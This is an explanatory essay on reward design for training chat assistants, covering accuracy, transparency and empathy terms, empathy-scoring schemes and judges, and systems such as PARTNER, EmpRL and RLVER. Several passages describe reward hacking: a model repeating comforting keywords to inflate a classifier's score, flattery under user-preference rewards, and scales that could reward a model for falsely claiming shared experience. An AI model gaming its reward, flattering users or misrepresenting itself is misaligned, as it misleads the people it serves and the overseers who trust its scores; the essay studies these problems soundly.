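# Rewarding transparency and empathy alongside accuracy in reinforcement learning: reward design and proxy gaming

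## How reward functions work, and why accuracy alone is thought too little

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system tries something, a rule called the reward function gives the attempt a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the system so that attempts with high rewards become more common. The developers of chat assistants such as ChatGPT use it late in training, after the underlying language model has learned to write fluently from a very large body of text. At this stage, the developers have to express everything they want from the assistant through the reward, which is a single number.

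For a question with a known answer, the obvious reward is accuracy, with one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. Some researchers think this is too little for an assistant that people consult about their health or their marriages, and they propose adding other terms to the reward. One is transparency, which roughly means that the model states what is uncertain in its reply and shows what the reply is based on. Another is empathy, which roughly means that the reply suits the state of the person reading it. To reward either quality, someone first has to measure it as a number, and a model can learn to raise that number without becoming more transparent or empathetic.

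### From a prompt to an update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model flatter users, describes how OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI takes a model that has learned from general text and first applies supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good example replies without any reward. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the developers give the model a prompt, rate the replies it writes, and change the model so that it becomes more likely to write the highly rated ones and less likely to write the others.

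The model in training is called the policy, because it amounts to a rule that gives each possible reply to a prompt a probability. It draws its replies at random according to those probabilities, so it can answer the same prompt in several different ways, and the differences between those answers are what training works on. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an introductory book on these methods, builds the whole subject on one relation:

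change in the model's parameters ∝ advantage × (the direction that makes this reply more likely)

The advantage is how much better a reply scored than the others it is compared with. A positive advantage makes the reply more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. A simple version is the reply's reward minus the average reward of the other replies to the same prompt. Suppose the policy writes four answers to a factual question, two right (reward 1) and two wrong (reward 0). For a right answer, the other three average 1/3, so its advantage is 2/3. For a wrong answer, the other three average 2/3, so its advantage is −2/3. If all four are right, every advantage is zero and training on that prompt changes nothing, even though the person who asked might react differently to each answer. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training models to reason,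 also compares replies to the same prompt.

These algorithms assign a single advantage to the whole reply. If a reply opens kindly and then makes a false claim, the update makes both more likely or both less likely. Training can separate their effects on the reward only over many samples, in which kind openings appear with and without false claims.

Lambert lists crude failures of this loop, in which models repeat themselves, switch languages, or write mathematics that is easy to follow and extremely wrong. The usual remedy is to penalise drift. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, called the reference model, and subtract from the reward an amount that grows as the policy moves away from it. They measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a sampled reply, this is the log of the probability that the policy gives the reply,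 minus the log of the probability that the reference model gives it. The penalty is therefore largest for text that the policy now favours and the reference model would hardly ever have written.

With the penalty in place, the best possible policy has an exact form:

π_best(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y a reply, R the reward before the penalty, π_ref the reference model and β the strength of the penalty. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Training therefore shifts the reference model's probabilities towards replies with high reward. Suppose the reference model gives two replies equal probability and one of them earns a full point more. With β = 0.5, that reply ends up about 7.4 times as likely as the other. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. Real runs stop short of this optimum, but the formula shows the direction of training and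 how strongly the result depends on β.

Most developers who train on human preferences still used this penalty as of 2026, but many who train reasoning models on checkable answers have switched it off.

Supervised fine-tuning can also change how warm or candid a model sounds, so it matters whether an experiment used that method or reinforcement learning. Lambert reports a comparison by Chu and colleagues (2025) in which models learned a navigation task with absolute directions and were then tested on relative ones. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy per step on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning cut it from 80.8% to 1.3%. This is an extreme result from one task, but it is reason enough not to assume that a finding about a model trained to imitate warm replies will hold for a model rewarded for warmth.

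### Where the number comes from

For some prompts, a program can score the response by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running the model's code against a set of tests. But nobody can write such a program for most of what people ask. Lambert illustrates this with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different chatbot. The question of which poem is better has no right answer, unlike the question of who is president.

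When there is no correct answer to check a reply against, as with a poem, developers use preferences instead. People pick the better of two replies, over many pairs, and a separate model, the reward model, learns from their choices to predict how good a reply is. Developers then train the policy against the reward model's predictions, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer can also replace the human raters with an AI judge, a language model instructed to score another model's replies. The instructions often include a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for the judge to mark as met or unmet.

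Each of these numbers is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. Even a check on the final answer is a proxy, since a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning and still receive full reward. A reward model is a looser proxy. Lambert writes that, at best, it compresses many dimensions of preference into a single number. The human choices it learns from are also less stable than the mathematics assumes. People choose differently depending on how a screen presents the options, and their preferences can shift during a long series of comparisons. Proxy gaming, called "reward hacking" in much of the literature, occurs when a policy raises its proxy score while the intended quality stays flat or falls.

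### The case for more terms

If the reward measures only accuracy, two equally accurate replies earn the same reward, so the best policy keeps the ratio between their probabilities the same as in the starting model. If that model wrote the curt version of a correct answer nine times as often as the considerate version, the trained model will too. The same holds for a correct answer that sets out its evidence and one that merely asserts its conclusion. Without the drift penalty, nothing in the objective keeps these qualities stable, and they can shift along with whatever wording tends to accompany correct answers.

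Doubt fares worse still. If "I don't know" earns nothing and a guess sometimes earns a point, guessing pays.

The idea that an assistant owes people more than accuracy is older than most of the reward functions that try to capture it. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. Their descriptions of these terms cover much of both transparency and empathy. Under honesty, they ask for calibration (a model that claims 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time) and candour about what the model knows and can do. Under helpfulness, they ask for "appropriate levels of sensitivity, insight, and discretion". They also warn that it is not enough for a model to imitate the replies people expect from a humble and honest-seeming expert.

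Askell and colleagues expected the aims of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to conflict. An honest reply can hurt the feelings of the person it is meant to help, and they thought the best behaviour would involve a compromise. In an appendix, they considered whether such conflicts within one person's interests are superficial. If honesty matters because people value it, then it may reduce to helpfulness and harmlessness, and one standard would settle every case. They still listed honesty separately for a practical reason, that it is important and distinct enough to need its own attention. A designer who adds a separate reward term for transparency or empathy does so for much the same reason. Nobody has an overall score that captures everything that makes a reply good, so the designer separately scores the qualities that the overall score seems likely to miss.

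That 2021 work tested the aims with prompts and preference models, and left reinforcement learning for later. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used reinforcement learning and reported that the training had improved honesty but was "just scratching the surface of that problem". By 2025 OpenAI was describing a mixture of reward signals as its normal practice. These include whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published specification for model behaviour, and whether users like it. OpenAI writes that the set of signals and their relative weighting shape the resulting behaviour. The list does not name transparency or empathy, but it is open-ended, and the signal for what users like probably reflects some of both.

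Keerthana and Gupta (2025), in *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning*, include an explicit emotional term in the reward function. Their proposal is for systems that choose interventions for people with depression, addiction or serious mental illness, where a reward for engagement alone could favour a message that the person is in no state to receive. The reward adds a weighted score for engagement to a weighted score for how well the action fits the user's emotional state, then subtracts a penalty for any safety violation. It has no separate term for accuracy. The proposal is conceptual and leaves simulations for future work. It also relies on another proxy, because a separate module would have to infer the user's emotional state from text, tone of voice or self-reports.

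Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a reason not to rely on people's preferences alone to teach models empathy. They argue that training on immediate preferences works when a person can judge success on the spot, as with working code, but works badly for relationships and hard decisions, where what people want to hear often differs from what serves them. They want AI companies to offer an optional mode that serves users' long-term well-being. A trained therapist can support a client without accepting every story the client brings. But when raters reward affirmation, models learn to conflate supporting a person with endorsing what the person believes. A separate empathy term could in principle reward support without rewarding endorsement, provided that the human or automated scorer can tell them apart.

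The same paper also gives reason to doubt that adding more reward terms will help. The outcomes Anderson and colleagues care about, such as less regret or better relationships, may take weeks to appear and are hard to observe at scale. Training therefore uses signals that are always available instead, and they give "emotional resonance" as an example. The policy then learns to do well on the substitute. They support this argument with reported cases, not a training experiment of their own, but an empathy score for a single reply is plainly such a substitute.

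The opposing worry is that the policy can game each new reward term. OpenAI makes the point mildly, writing that better and more comprehensive signals produce better models, "but each one has its quirks". The worry is greater for empathy than for accuracy. A wrong reply is unlikely to score well when it is checked against a known answer, but it is much easier for a reply to seem kind to a judge without being empathetic. Adding the judge's score to the accuracy score therefore gives the policy a second, quite possibly easier, way to reach a high total.

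Leaving out an explicit empathy term also has drawbacks. An accuracy-only reward leaves empathy at whatever level the starting model or an accident of training produces. A reward model trained on general preferences already rewards empathy, but it combines empathy with flattery and everything else raters happened to like, so designers have no separate score to inspect. How much an explicit term improves on this depends on how well its score tracks empathy and how strongly training optimizes that score.

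### Three terms and three replies

The simplest way to put accuracy, transparency and empathy into one reward is to add them up:

R = w_a·A + w_t·T + w_e·E

The reward is a weighted sum of three terms, A, T and E, which score a single reply for accuracy, transparency and empathy, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The designer chooses the fixed weights w_a, w_t and w_e. Setting w_t and w_e to zero rewards accuracy alone. Otherwise, the weights determine how much of a gain in one term offsets a loss in another. If w_e is half of w_a, a gain of 0.2 in empathy makes up for a loss of 0.1 in accuracy. Designers can also combine the terms in other ways, such as counting empathy only when accuracy passes a threshold.

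For example, an anxious person with flu might have antibiotics left over from an old prescription and want to hear that they will help. They will not, because a virus causes flu and antibiotics act on bacteria. The policy writes three replies. Reply A is correct but cold, saying no without acknowledging the person's worry. Reply B is fairly kind but only half corrects the mistake, saying that antibiotics are not usually the right treatment for flu but perhaps would do no harm. Reply C is comforting but wrong, promising that the tablets will soon bring relief.

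| Reply | Accuracy (A) | Transparency (T) | Empathy (E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, cold | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| B: half-corrects, fairly kind | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C: comforting, wrong | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The numbers are invented, but we assume they measure the qualities of these three replies correctly, so any problem comes from how the reward combines them and not from a judge's mistakes. (Calling reply C fully empathic is debatable, since false comfort could harm this person, but we set that aside here.) Transparency is the same in every row, so under a weighted sum only accuracy and empathy can affect the ranking.

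When accuracy is the only reward, subtracting the average of the other two replies' rewards from each reply's own gives advantages of 0.70 for reply A, −0.05 for reply B and −0.65 for reply C. Training makes the cold correction more likely and the false comfort much less likely, which is surely right for someone about to take the wrong medicine. Reply A's empathy score of 0.1 doesn't affect the calculation. That may not matter if the person reads the flat no and leaves the tablets alone, but it matters a good deal if they stop reading and take them. A reply that was both correct and kind would score higher than all three under any positive weights, but training can only reinforce replies that the policy writes, and this group doesn't contain one.

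## What empathy means and how well it can be scored

In a real reward, a person or a program has to produce the empathy scores that the antibiotics example assumed. The designer first has to decide what the scores should measure, because people use "empathy" for several things that don't always occur together.

### What the word covers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* defines empathy in the proper sense as resonating with another person's feelings or thoughts while knowing that they are the other person's. This excludes merely catching a mood, as when someone turns gloomy in a gloomy room. Sympathy is concern for a person in trouble, and it doesn't require feeling what they feel. Cognitive empathy is knowing or inferring what someone feels by any means, including general knowledge about depression. A person can have one of these without the others. For instance, someone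 can share another person's pain so intensely that they are too overwhelmed to feel concern for that person.

*Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides empathy into affective, cognitive and motivational kinds, which roughly mean sharing a feeling, understanding it and caring about the person. All three are states of the person who replies, and putting them into words is a separate skill. In the study, 968 people each held three short text conversations with a language model that played someone in trouble, such as someone who had just lost a job, and an AI judge scored their messages. How empathetic people said they were had no relation to how well they expressed empathy. Messages reliably improved for 21.6% of the people who received feedback from an AI coach, against 2.9% of those who received no feedback.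 People can therefore get better at wording empathy within one session, whether or not the feeling behind it changes.

The recipient's sense of being understood is different again, since a well-worded message can miss.

| Sense of "empathy" | What the text of a reply reveals |
|---|---|
| Sharing the person's feeling | Nothing reliable, since anyone can write "I feel sad for you" |
| Understanding the feeling | Something, because a reader can compare the reply with what the person wrote |
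| Caring about the person | Very little, since kind wording costs almost nothing to produce |
| Expressing any of these in words | Almost everything |
| The recipient's sense of being understood | Enough for a guess, which only the recipient can confirm |

According to Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026), psychologists have mostly studied empathy as a trait. Research on scoring text treats it as a form of communication, which is sensible for a reward based only on the text. But a high score then means that the reply contains empathic wording, and any further conclusion is an inference.

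Two invented cases show how wrong that inference can be. A woman writes that her father has died after years of illness, that everyone keeps offering condolences, and that she mostly feels relieved. The reply is "I feel so sad for you. You must be devastated. Are you feeling alone without him?" The reply is warm but wrong about how she feels. She may well feel less understood than before she wrote, and perhaps a little ashamed of her relief.

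In the other case, a man writes in a panic that he has missed the deadline for a housing benefit form. The reply tells him that the office accepts late forms until Friday and which page he still has to sign. It doesn't mention feelings, but it depends on accurately understanding what frightens him, and it could calm him more than sympathy would. It could also strike him as brusque, and we can't tell from the text alone whether it would. A designer who wants people to feel understood would probably want the second reply to score higher.

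### A scale from 0 to 6

The main scheme for scoring empathy in text, EPITOME, gives the opposite ranking. Sharma, Miner and colleagues developed it with clinical psychologists for online forums where untrained volunteers answer people in distress, and described it in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (2020). Annotators score a reply from 0 to 2 on each of three components, for a total of 0 to 6. The examples below all answer the post "I am about to have an anxiety attack".

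| Component | Weak (1 point) | Strong (2 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions: expressing warmth, compassion or concern | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretations: communicating an understanding of the person's feelings | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Explorations: asking about feelings the post doesn't state | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

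The warm misreading could earn all six points. An annotator might refuse the two points for interpretation, since the definition requires an understanding inferred from the post, but the levels depend on how specific a reply is and include no deduction for being wrong. The other four points would stand. The reply about the benefit form earns zero because Sharma and colleagues count replies that only give advice or facts as showing no empathy. This rule follows older scales from therapy, and it makes sense for someone on the edge of an anxiety attack. It suits a general assistant less well because many of its users ask for advice or facts.

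A second difficulty arises when a language model writes the reply. Annotators can also give full marks for interpretation when the writer describes a similar experience, such as having anxiety attacks too. A volunteer may be able to say that truthfully, but a model can't. A reward built on this scale would therefore reinforce false statements by the policy about itself, which a transparency term should punish. The policy could avoid this conflict by writing "This must be terrifying", which earns the same two points without claiming a similar experience, but the scale doesn't score that honest reply any higher.

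Sharma and colleagues trained eight crowdworkers to label about 10,000 pairs of posts and replies, then trained a classifier to predict the labels. On data from TalkLife, a peer-support platform, the classifier was 80% to 88% accurate on the three components. Its mistakes are relevant to using it as a reward. It sometimes missed a brief "Sorry to hear that!" before a long list of instructions, and it classified the stock phrase "You are not alone" as a strong interpretation.

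They also ran the classifier over 235,000 TalkLife exchanges, where the average total was 1.09 out of 6. Strong expressions of empathy were associated with 45% more likes from the person seeking help. Strong explorations drew 44% fewer likes but 47% more replies than no exploration, a difference that the total score doesn't show because it adds the components together. These are correlations, so they don't show that the empathic wording caused the response.

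In a small trial, three people rewrote replies with feedback from the classifier and raised their average score from 0.8 to 3.0. One reply had recommended meditation for anxiety. The new version first said that the writer had struggled with the same thing and was pained to hear of it. It may well be a better reply, but it also shows how quickly a few added phrases can raise the score. Researchers have since used scores of this kind to train language models.

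### Where judges agree

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared experts, crowdworkers and language models on 200 conversations, using EPITOME and three other schemes. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. On EPITOME the experts agreed well about explorations (a median of 0.76), moderately about emotional reactions (0.53) and poorly about interpretations (0.29). It is much harder to see whether a reply communicates understanding (interpretation) than whether it asks a question (exploration). Yet a scorer would have to rely on the interpretation component to catch the mistake about the relieved daughter.

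Sharma and colleagues reported an average agreement of 0.69 among their crowdworkers, whom they had trained with phone calls and corrections. Kumar and colleagues gave their experts little training and regard their figures as a lower bound, so better instructions would probably raise agreement. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another. Across all 21 questions in the four schemes, median agreement was 0.60 between the model and the experts and 0.58 between experts.

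In one of the datasets, however, the recipients, who had shared a problem, rated the replies themselves. Crowdworkers matched their ratings better than experts did on six of the nine questions, and the median agreement for those ratings was 0.33 for crowdworkers and 0.11 for experts. Kumar and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers and recipients both just rate generously, which would make their ratings similar without any shared insight. Even so, an AI judge could match experts closely and still be a poor guide to whether the recipient felt understood.

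*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, October 2026) mainly examines whether training for warmth reduces accuracy, but it also tests evaluators on a task closer to what a reward has to do, which is to tell apart several replies to the same message. To build their own evaluators, the researchers trained DeBERTa, a language model that can be trained to score text, on about 45,000 texts with empathy ratings, including dialogues and short essays reacting to news stories.

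For the test, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote an empathetic reply to each question and a colder one with similar length and content. A smaller model added a short neutral reply. People rated replies one at a time from 1 to 5, and the median of three to five ratings determined which reply in a pair counted as more empathetic. The percentages show how often each evaluator picked that reply.

| Evaluator | Overall | Empathetic reply against a colder one of similar length | Empathetic reply against a short neutral one |
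|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 79.7% | 59.7% | 99.7% |
| GPT-4o | 77.9% | 57.2% | 98.7% |
| DeBERTa, trained on ratings and comparisons | 78.0% | 58.3% | 97.7% |
| DeBERTa, sorting texts into five levels | 75.7% | 60.7% | 90.7% |
| Earlier warmth score | 31.2% | 50.7% | 11.7% |

Gemini-2.5-Flash's overall agreement with people, about 80%, averages two very different results. It agreed with them almost every time when one reply was long and kind and the other was short and neutral, but only about 60% of the time on subtler pairs. Shi and colleagues counted near-ties as disagreements, which lowers these figures and means that random guessing wouldn't score exactly 50%, but the drop between the two kinds of pairs is still large.

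The subtler pairs are probably the better guide for reinforcement learning, because the replies in a training group all come from one policy and tend to be similar in length and style. An evaluator that can distinguish a paragraph of comfort from one flat sentence may be of little use when every reply is a paragraph of comfort.

The earlier warmth score came from GPT-2, a small, old language model. It did so badly overall because it tended to rate the short neutral reply higher. In a set of handwritten examples, "Just OK." scored 0.187 and a three-part message of sympathy scored 0.091. A policy trained to raise this score might have learned to be terse. On pairs of similar length, the score was only six to ten percentage points behind the other evaluators in the table, so the large gap in the overall column reflects reply length more than the ability to recognize empathy.

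### Getting a number from an order

People disagreed widely on absolute ratings, both in how generous they were and in how much of the scale they used. Shi and colleagues found that they still tended to agree on which reply to a question was more empathetic. But in the main rating study nobody rated two replies to the same question, so its orderings compare the medians of different small groups. A strict group could easily reverse the order of two closely rated replies. Some of the disagreement on subtle pairs may therefore be noise in the human ratings.

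A reward still needs a number, and averaging the ratings mixes the quality of the reply with the generosity of whoever happened to rate it. Asking each rater to compare two replies removes that problem. Reward models usually turn such comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which s₁ and s₂ are the scores of the two replies:

P(people prefer reply 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

If 73% of people prefer reply 1, its score is 1 higher than reply 2's, and if 88% do, it is 2 higher. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change these percentages, which suits GRPO because it also uses only the differences between scores. But the size of the gap reflects how consistently people prefer one reply, not how much more empathetic it is. Adding "I'm so sorry" to a reply might make it win 95% of comparisons, a gap of almost 3, even though the reply is hardly more helpful to anyone.

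The size of the gap between empathy scores matters once a designer adds empathy to accuracy. In the antibiotics example, the replies scored 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 for empathy. If empathy counts one and a half times as much as accuracy, and transparency is left out, the false comfort beats the cold correction by 1.6 points to 1.15. If the empathy scores were 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 instead, the cold correction would win by 1.6 to 1.0, even though raters would still rank the replies in the same order for empathy. Agreement on order is therefore enough to decide which way training should push on empathy alone, but not how much accuracy a gain in empathy is worth.

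Shi and colleagues ran into a smaller version of this problem. Training an evaluator on comparisons as well as ratings pushed some scores above 1, the intended maximum. When they narrowed the range of the training ratings to leave room, the evaluator's agreement with people fell from 78% to 70%.

### Perceived empathy and sycophancy

An evaluator that reproduces human judgements perfectly could still reward sycophancy, if people see empathy in replies that merely agree with the user. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on this. It aims to measure sycophancy in conversations about personal troubles and moral dilemmas, where there is no correct answer to check the model against.

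Across three studies with 877 participants in total, each person read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot's behaviour. The researchers began with 30 statements and kept the eight that held together statistically. These fall into three groups:

- Uncritical agreement covers supporting the user's view without disagreeing or questioning assumptions.
- Obsequiousness covers excessive flattery and eagerness to please.
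- Excitement covers enthusiasm about the conversation.

In the second and third studies, the researchers used chatbots instructed either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them. Readers could easily tell the two kinds apart. On average, they rated the flattering chatbot's sycophancy 4.09 out of 5 and the challenging one's 2.70 in the second study, and 3.94 and 2.92 in the third.

Readers also rated the chatbots' empathy, and those ratings correlated modestly with sycophancy (0.32 in the second study and 0.24 in the third). In both studies, perceived empathy correlated at 0.45 with excitement and 0.34 with uncritical agreement, but hardly at all with obsequiousness (0.09 and −0.06). Penalising only flattery would therefore leave most of the overlap between empathy and sycophancy in place. A policy could still look more empathetic by being enthusiastic and not questioning the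 user, much like the reply that promised relief from antibiotics.

The correlations don't show that empathy causes sycophancy, or the reverse. The less sycophantic chatbots had instructions to challenge people, and readers may have found that unkind. They might have rated a chatbot as empathetic if it corrected users gently. The readers were also outsiders, and Rehani and colleagues suspect that people notice flattery less when it is directed at them.

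They then had three language models apply the scale to 838 conversations. All three clearly distinguished the two kinds of chatbot, and the researchers conclude that models can do this rating at scale. But their results give some reason for caution about the scores on individual items. Human readers rated the chatbots about 0.4 points apart on excitement, while the language models rated them 1.9 to 2.2 points apart. The models' scores on every item may reflect a single overall judgment of each chatbot, which would be a serious flaw in a judge meant to score empathy separately from agreement.

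### Whether simulated empathy counts

Some critics think it is misconceived to score an AI system's empathy, since a system without feelings has none. Perry (2023) states this conclusion in the title of *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*. In a 2021 paper on health care, Halpern, Montemayor and Fairweather argued that simulating empathy with AI is impossible because AI cannot experience emotion, and immoral because patients in distress deserve human empathy, as summarised in San Francisco State University's *In New Paper, Faculty Members Argue AI Is No Substitute for Empathy* (2021).

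How much the first claim rules out depends on how empathy is defined. If it means sharing a feeling, and language models have no feelings, then they have no empathy. But empathy can also mean understanding a feeling, and *Reading between the lines* (2026) found that language models match or exceed people at inferring emotions from text. It concluded that the meaning of the words alone can be enough for an accurate judgement. A model that lacks everything the critics care about might therefore still recognise that a daughter is relieved and avoid telling her that she must be devastated.

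Defenders mostly concede that AI does not feel empathy, but deny that this settles much. *In praise of empathic AI* uses the neutral phrase "expressions of empathy", accepts that AI simulates them, and asks when they help people and when they do damage. It cites a study in which health professionals rated the bedside manner of ChatGPT's answers to medical questions from an online forum above that of physicians' answers. AusDoc's *We’ve built a system where AI provides the empathy* reports on a later review, in which raters found AI replies more empathic than those of health professionals in 13 of 15 studies. However, these studies had third parties rate written replies, so they only weakly support the defenders' position if the effect on the recipient is what matters.

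Earlier research cited in Kumar and colleagues' coaching experiment found that people feel less heard when they believe a reply comes from AI than when they believe a comparable one comes from a person. Critics can take this as a sign that people want someone to care about them, and that wording can't replace that. Defenders can answer that an AI reply may help even if a human one would help more. But anyone who judges empathy by its effects has to count this effect too, and doing so could reward a model for obscuring that it is a machine, for example by claiming to have been through the same thing, since this might make people feel better understood.

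*What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) takes the middle position that the requirements depend on the job. An AI that assists a human carer needs less than one that provides the care itself. The paper treats feeling truly cared for as essential for patients in therapy or long-term treatment of chronic illness, and cites the view that they must see the carer as genuinely motivated to help. That seems right, and it means the critics' objection matters a great deal for an AI therapist and hardly at all for an assistant that explains a benefit form.

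The dispute about feelings has a limited effect on reward design, because no text score measures feelings. Both sides give reasons to consider how a response affects the reader as well as how it is worded. University of Leicester's *AI is beating doctors at empathy* calls for research on patient outcomes, missed diagnoses and the long-term effect on the therapeutic relationship, "not just whether responses sound empathic to raters".

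## Training language models on empathy scores

Researchers began using empathy scores as rewards for training language models within about a year of the publication of EPITOME's 0 to 6 scale, which was designed to score existing replies. In the early designs, a small classifier supplies the score. In most later ones, the score comes from a large language model that either grades replies or plays an upset user. Training usually raised the score, often by a lot, but it is harder to tell how much of the gain a person would notice.

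### Classifiers as scorers

All four researchers who created EPITOME also worked on PARTNER, a model that edits the replies volunteers write on TalkLife. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support*, built it on GPT-2. PARTNER takes two sentences of a reply at a time, picks a place to insert or replace a sentence, and generates the new sentence. It can also stop and leave the reply alone. Its reward is a weighted sum:

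R = 1 × (change in empathy) + 10 × (fluency) + 0.1 × (coherence) + 0.1 × (specificity)

- Change in empathy is the EPITOME classifier's total for the edited reply minus its total for the original, so it can run from −6 to 6.
- Fluency is the typical probability that GPT-2 gives each word of the edited reply, a number between 0 and 1.
- Coherence is another classifier's estimate that the new sentence belongs with the sentences around it.
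- Specificity measures how well the post and the reply predict each other. "I understand how you feel" could answer almost any post, so it gives little help in guessing which post it answers.

The researchers tried 0.1, 1 and 10 for each weight and kept the combination that worked best. The terms have very different ranges, so the weight of 10 on fluency doesn't mean that fluency matters ten times as much as empathy.

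Before reinforcement learning, the researchers removed strongly empathic sentences from real replies and trained the model to put them back. This supervised stage alone raised empathy by 0.75 points per reply, and reinforcement learning increased the gain to 1.64. The replies also became a little less varied.

The same classifier supplied the reward and measured these gains, and it is only about 80% accurate. Sharma, Lin and colleagues therefore asked six graduate students in clinical psychology to compare replies. The students found PARTNER's replies more empathic than those of four rival systems. But they preferred a rewrite by someone with clinical training over PARTNER's version 80% to 90% of the time.

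An example the researchers use to explain the task shows a risk in this kind of editing. Someone writes, "I can't deal with this part of my bipolar. I need help." The improved reply begins, "Being Manic is no fun. It's scary!" The post doesn't mention mania, and bipolar disorder also brings depression. If the writer is depressed, the added sentences misread the writer's state, but they could still earn points for interpretation, like the reply that misread the relieved daughter.

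A second early system shows how a policy can exploit an empathy classifier when the other reward terms don't prevent it. Law, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *A Multilingual Virtual Guide for Self-Attachment Technique*, built a Mandarin chatbot for a self-help method in which people imagine caring for themselves as children. The chatbot follows a fixed script, and the researchers trained a small language model to rewrite its lines more empathetically. The reward was again a weighted sum, combining one classifier's score for empathy, another's score for whether the new line kept the original meaning, and a fluency term that included a penalty for every repeated word.

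When Law and colleagues removed the repetition penalty, the model began repeating keywords and empathetic terms, though they don't report how often. The likely reason is that the classifiers had learned from natural sentences, in which comforting words are a good sign of empathy. Those sentences gave them no evidence that the fifth comforting word in a row is worse than the first. The empathy reward was also the classifier's raw score, which has no upper limit, so repetition could keep raising it. The penalty stopped the repetition, but it wouldn't stop a policy from stringing together different comforting words.

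The researchers also found that results varied greatly between training runs and depended heavily on the weights, so they built a simpler version with supervised learning. They tested the chatbots on 42 people, who weren't patients, for five days each. Of those who used the reinforcement-learning version, 85% agreed that it seemed highly empathetic, compared with 86% for the supervised version. The reinforcement-learning version did better on fluency (96% against 77%) and worse on engagement (85% against 93%). With so few people, these gaps may not mean much, but the trial gives no sign that rewarding empathy made the chatbot seem more empathetic than supervised learning did.

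EmpRL takes a different approach to the same problem. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Empathy Level Alignment via Reinforcement Learning for Empathetic Response Generation*, reward a reply for showing as much empathy as a human reply to the same message, instead of as much as possible. The human replies come from EmpatheticDialogues, a public collection of about 25,000 conversations in which one person describes an emotional situation and another responds. Three classifiers, one for each EPITOME component, label the human reply as showing no, weak or strong empathy of that kind. The same classifiers then read the model's reply, and the reward is

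R = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

where each p is the probability that a classifier gives to the human reply's level. (Ma and colleagues write this with exponentials and cross-entropies, but it comes to the same thing.) Suppose the human listener offered mild sympathy and asked a good question. If the model's reply matches all three levels with probability 0.9, it earns about 0.73. If the model adds a gushing sentence and the probability of a match on sympathy falls to 0.1, the reward drops to about 0.08. Piling on comfort therefore costs the policy reward, whereas PARTNER's empathy term would pay for it.

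EmpRL needs a human reply for every training prompt and treats that reply's level of empathy as correct. It compares only the levels of empathy, not the content, so a generated reply can misread the person it is answering and still earn full reward if its level matches.

Training raised the agreement between the model's empathy levels and the human ones from 65.7 to 69.4 out of 100, again according to the classifiers that supplied the reward. Three graduate students from the research team rated replies without knowing which system wrote them. They gave EmpRL 3.73 out of 5 for empathy, compared with 3.20 for Llama 3, a larger model trained only to imitate the human replies. ChatGPT, which was not trained on this dataset, got 4.19. In direct comparisons, the students preferred ChatGPT's reply 44% of the time and EmpRL's 10%, and rated the rest as ties.

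These systems are now mainly of historical interest because they used small language models, far weaker than today's assistants. But designs that use much stronger models still have the same basic difficulties with scoring.

### A simulated user as the scorer

PARTNER and EmpRL score a single reply. Tencent's *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025; later accepted at ICLR 2026) scores a whole conversation by how a simulated user feels when it ends. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, plays the user.

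Each character has a persona, a detailed backstory, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention that it must not reveal. One character may want sincere praise for something it did, while another may want help to reflect on its own part in an argument. After each reply from the policy, DeepSeek-V3 answers a fixed series of questions about what the reply is meant to convey, whether this fits the character's goal and hidden intention, what the character is thinking, and how the character feels about the reply. It then gives a number from −10 to 10, which changes a running emotion score between 0 and 100. DeepSeek-V3 writes the character's next message in a mood that matches the new score. If the score reaches 100, the character says thank you and goodbye. If it falls very low, the character ends the conversation.

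The reward is the final emotion score divided by 100. A conversation that leaves the character at 80 earns 0.8.

The "V" in RLVER stands for "verifiable". Wang, Ma and colleagues use the word because each change in the score comes with written reasons that refer to the character's persona, goals and conversation so far. They call the scores deterministic and contrast them with the opaque output of a learned reward model. The word has a different meaning in training on mathematics, where a program can compare the answer with a known one, because there is no known answer for how a person will feel.

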